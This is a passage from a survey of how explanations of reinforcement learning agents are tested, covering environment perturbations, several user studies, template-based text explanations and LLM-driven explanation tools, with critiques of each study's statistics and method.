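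Researchers can also predict how the agent will fail. Suppose the enemy in *LazyEnemy* freezes near the top of the screen while the ball travels towards the bottom. An agent that follows the enemy should move its paddle to the top, while an agent that is merely disrupted by the change could leave its paddle anywhere. Both agents would score equally badly, but a record of the two paddles' heights would distinguish them.

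## Testing explanations on people

Changing the environment can show whether an explanation of an agent is true, but not whether anyone can use it. To find that out, researchers show explanations to people. They measure four different outcomes, and papers often treat success at one as evidence for the others:

| Outcome | What participants do | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do in a new situation | Whether they can tell a good action from a bad one |
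| Finding faults | Say where the agent plays badly | Whether they would step in at the right moment |
| Reliance | Accept the agent's choice or overrule it | Whether they know why it is right or wrong |
| Liking | Rate the explanation, or their trust in the agent | Whether the explanation is true |

Someone who has watched a Pong agent for an hour might predict most of its moves without noticing that it follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

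### Predicting what the agent will do

Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants spent up to two hours examining 14 decisions by an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for each type of predicted reward, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each decision, participants first answered questions with only the game and score visible, so they had to use what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent makes its choices.

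Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either kind alone. The tutorial also described saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". Atrey and colleagues found researchers interpreting saliency maps this way without testing the interpretation.

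Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, scored predictions directly. Thirty-nine people recruited online watched demonstrations by two simulated robots and then predicted their routes through new grids. One robot was a taxi delivering a package. Each action reduced its reward by 1, mud reduced it further, and recharge stations increased it. The other robot lost less reward per action while riding a skateboard. Plain coloured shapes replaced the mud and the stations, so participants had to infer their effects on reward from the demonstrations.

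The participants practised in one of three ways. The control group predicted routes, and a second group also explained its predictions. A third group saw a wrong route based on a common mistake, explained the error and then gave the right route. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

Narayan counted correct routes and also measured *regret*, the reward lost by taking the predicted route instead of the best one. Suppose each step loses 1 point of reward and crossing mud loses 3 more. A four-step route through one patch of mud loses 7 points, and a six-step route around it loses 6. Someone who predicts the muddy route has a regret of 1, a smaller mistake than predicting a route that wanders around the grid.

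The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The type of practice made no significant difference to the number of correct routes (p = 0.53 on the first test and 0.87 on the second), to regret, or to how much people thought they had learned. Narayan still concludes in the thesis's abstract that wrong examples and self-explanation improve retention. On average, both of those groups gave more correct routes on the second test than on the first, while the control group gave fewer, but these changes did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group dropped out, compared with two from each of the other groups, which could have affected the comparison. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group, so the result is inconclusive.

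The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mainly about the rewards and penalties of features, such as whether a recharge station was worth the detour. They predicted routes better than most of the others, who mainly copied the demonstrations or restated the goal. This is encouraging for feature-based explanations, but only one to four people used each of the other styles. People who had already worked out the rewards may also have found it easier to write about them.

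### Following a tree is not predicting the agent

A study can appear to test whether people can predict an agent's actions while testing something much easier. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. They worked out the tree's action in four situations and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *ReShap* describes a similar study with 50 people.

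One question in *ReShap* gives values for three of the unnamed features, and comparing these values with the thresholds in the SILVER tree leads to action 7. Someone could answer correctly without knowing that the game has ghosts.

The researchers compared the answers with the tree's output, not with the original agent's actions. A perfect score would show that people can follow the tree, which is useful if the tree replaces the agent, but not that they understand the agent. *ReShap* presents its results only in charts and includes no comparison group. Its tree starts by checking feature 13, but the questions give no value for that feature, so the participants probably used the older SILVER tree. To support the earlier paper's claim of better "human understanding of agent behavior", researchers would need to ask people to predict the agent's actions with and without the tree.

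### Finding an agent's weaknesses

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether people could identify agents' weaknesses from short video clips of their play. A program selected the clips using an earlier version of the measures from the StarCraft study. In the game, the agent crosses a road full of cars and then a river by jumping on logs. For each of six scenarios, participants said where each agent usually spent more time and where, if anywhere, it needed more practice. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

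Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that clips need to cover several kinds of interesting moment for people to judge an agent's strengths and limitations correctly. This is plausible, since clips of only the best moments would hide the failures. But clips of rare moments can mislead people about how often something happens. If an agent drowns once in a hundred games and the summary includes that game, viewers may think it is bad at crossing rivers. Asking viewers where the agent spends its time is a good check on this, because researchers can compare the answers with records of play. Asking viewers separately how confident they are can reveal when a summary makes them sure of a wrong answer.

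### Trust and reliance

To measure how much people rely on an agent, a study has to give them a decision to make. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), 400 people chose between letting a drone act on its own and taking over the controls, and separately rated how much they trusted it. The choice is closer than the rating to what matters in practice, but relying on the drone more often is an improvement only if the drone makes good decisions.

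In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), 30 participants earned bonuses for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. The study is about language models that make plans, but the same scoring would work for reinforcement learning agents.

It is best to report the two parts of this score separately, as good decisions accepted and bad decisions rejected. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, 80 of them good. A person accepts 72 of the good ones and 10 of the 20 bad ones, judging 82 correctly. A persuasive explanation then leads this person to accept everything. The person now trusts the agent more but judges only 80 decisions correctly and catches none of the mistakes.

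Written explanations may be especially likely to cause overreliance. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people preferred text to graphics, and other research in which text made them rely too much on AI.

### Turning features into sentences

Terra and colleagues developed a way to write explanations from an agent's recorded behaviour. One of their agents tilts mobile phone antennas up or down to improve coverage and signal quality. The method has four steps:

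1. A language model turns a question such as "When will you uptilt?" into a database query, which retrieves every recorded step where the agent tilted an antenna up.
2. A program replaces each number with a level, such as low, medium or high. It can set the thresholds where they best separate the agent's actions.
3. K-means groups similar steps. Within each group, the program keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover a chosen share of the steps, usually 70%. It then keeps only the features whose level is the same in all of these combinations.
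4. A template joins the features in a group with "and", and joins the groups with "or".

The language model only interprets the question, and a template writes the explanation. When Terra and colleagues had three language models write the explanations from the data instead, the models left out information and made mistakes. Those models are well behind current ones, but anyone can also check how a template produced a sentence.

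The sentences are clear but not easy to read. For example, one part of the answer about tilting up applies when interference is below medium, the tilt is high, and signal quality, signal strength and throughput are all low. The full answer contains several alternatives like this.

### Testing the text by turning it back into rules

A reader who learns that the agent tilts up under some condition will expect it to do so whenever that condition holds. Terra and colleagues test this expectation by converting the text back into rules. Each pairing of a condition c with an action a gets a weight:

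$$w(c,a) = \frac{\text{steps where } c \text{ holds and the agent takes } a}{\text{steps where } c \text{ holds}}$$

If a condition holds in 200 steps and the agent tilts up in 150 of them, the weight for tilting up is 0.75. The rules output the action with the highest total weight, and if no condition holds, they use the closest condition. Because they output a single action, they can't score well by permitting every action, which was possible with the activation rate in the warehouse study.

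The researchers measured how often the rules agreed with the agent, and then let the rules control the task:

| Task | Agreement with the agent | Result when the rules were in control |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill (MountainCar) | 94% | Reached the top in some episodes |
| Antennas, six levels per feature | 80% | 91% of the agent's reward |
| Antennas, two levels per feature | 70% | 98% of the agent's reward |
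| CartPole, two levels per feature | 73% | Failed |
| Lunar Lander, two levels per feature | 41% | Failed |

Terra and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong actions in a few critical states. In the antenna task, the rules that agreed more often with the agent earned less reward, so a high reward is again weak evidence that an explanation describes the agent. The reward is also hard to interpret without knowing how much antennas with a fixed tilt would earn.

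The agreement figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers tested the explanations on the same recorded steps they used to write them. The test also assumes an unusually capable reader, who remembers every condition, adds up the weights and finds the nearest match when nothing fits.

The method exposes problems that would be hard to see by reading the text. An older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, produced no explanations for CartPole or MountainCar because every combination of high and low values could occur with the same action. The new method sometimes gives the same condition for two different actions. Averaged over the four tasks, using six levels instead of two reduced these duplicates from 2.9 to 0.6 and raised the F1 score from 59% to 75%. It also raised the average number of conditions from about 15 to 21, so the more accurate explanation takes longer to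 read.

### Letting language models choose the explanation

*TalkToAgent* gives language models a larger role. It explains an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. The agent has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels, which is difficult because each pump affects both tanks.

A language model called the coordinator reads the user's question and picks a tool. It uses SHAP for questions about which features influenced an action, and a simulation of future rewards, split by type and time, for questions about what the agent is trying to achieve. For "what if" questions, the system reruns part of the simulation with different actions. If the user asks for more conservative control, for example, the system might move each pump's voltage only 30% of the way to its new value at each step. Another model then explains the resulting charts in words.

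On 90 test questions written by the researchers, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time with a few examples in its instructions and 96.6% without them. The smallest model tested scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most of the errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle.

Some requests require new code, such as replacing the agent with a simple on-off controller. One language model writes the code, a second checks whether the resulting behaviour matches the request, and a third suggests corrections. Without the third, the system often repeated the same error, such as using lists of the wrong length. Some programs ran but didn't do what the user had asked. The second model caught cases of this but may have missed others, since language models make mistakes.

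Choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on users, and one published example shows why their judgement isn't enough. When the target levels change, the water in tank 1 at first moves the wrong way. A user asks whether doing the opposite for a while would prevent this. The system replies that it would amplify the wrong-way movement and destabilise both lower tanks. But the researchers, describing the same experiment, write that doing the opposite immediately reduced the wrong-way movement in tank 1 and made it worse in tank 2. In both accounts, control got worse overall, but they conflict on the effect in tank 1, which is what the user asked about.

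The researchers also found and corrected an error in their SHAP code after making one of the paper's main figures. They report that it changed the results only slightly. A larger error could have produced an equally fluent explanation, and a user who saw only the text could not have detected it.

### Should people or automatic measures decide?

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence should count most. Automatic measures can compare an explanation with the agent in thousands of states, and anyone can repeat the test. User studies are slow, and small ones can easily be inconclusive, as Narayan's was. Terra and colleagues warn that human evaluation is prone to bias. Even experts can come up with a convincing interpretation of wrong numbers, as Beechey and colleagues did with Shapley values they had accidentally swapped.

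The argument for user studies is that explanations are meant for people, and automatic measures miss much of what makes them useful. Renaming "distance to the nearest ghost" to "feature 12" wouldn't change a decision tree's agreement with the agent, but readers would learn almost nothing from the tree. The number of conditions roughly measures readability, but it can't distinguish ten familiar conditions from ten obscure ones.

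Automatic tests measure whether an explanation is true of the agent, while user studies measure whether people understand it, so neither can replace the other. It makes sense to run the automatic test first, because being easy to understand doesn't count in a false explanation's favor. In a user study, researchers can then have people who have seen the explanation predict the agent's real actions, and compare their predictions with those of people who have only watched it play.

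The situations in that study must be chosen carefully, because a false explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose people are told that a Pong agent follows the ball, when it actually follows the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong, they would still predict most of its moves correctly, because the paddle is nearly always level with the ball. They would start to make mistakes in *LazyEnemy*, where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball.
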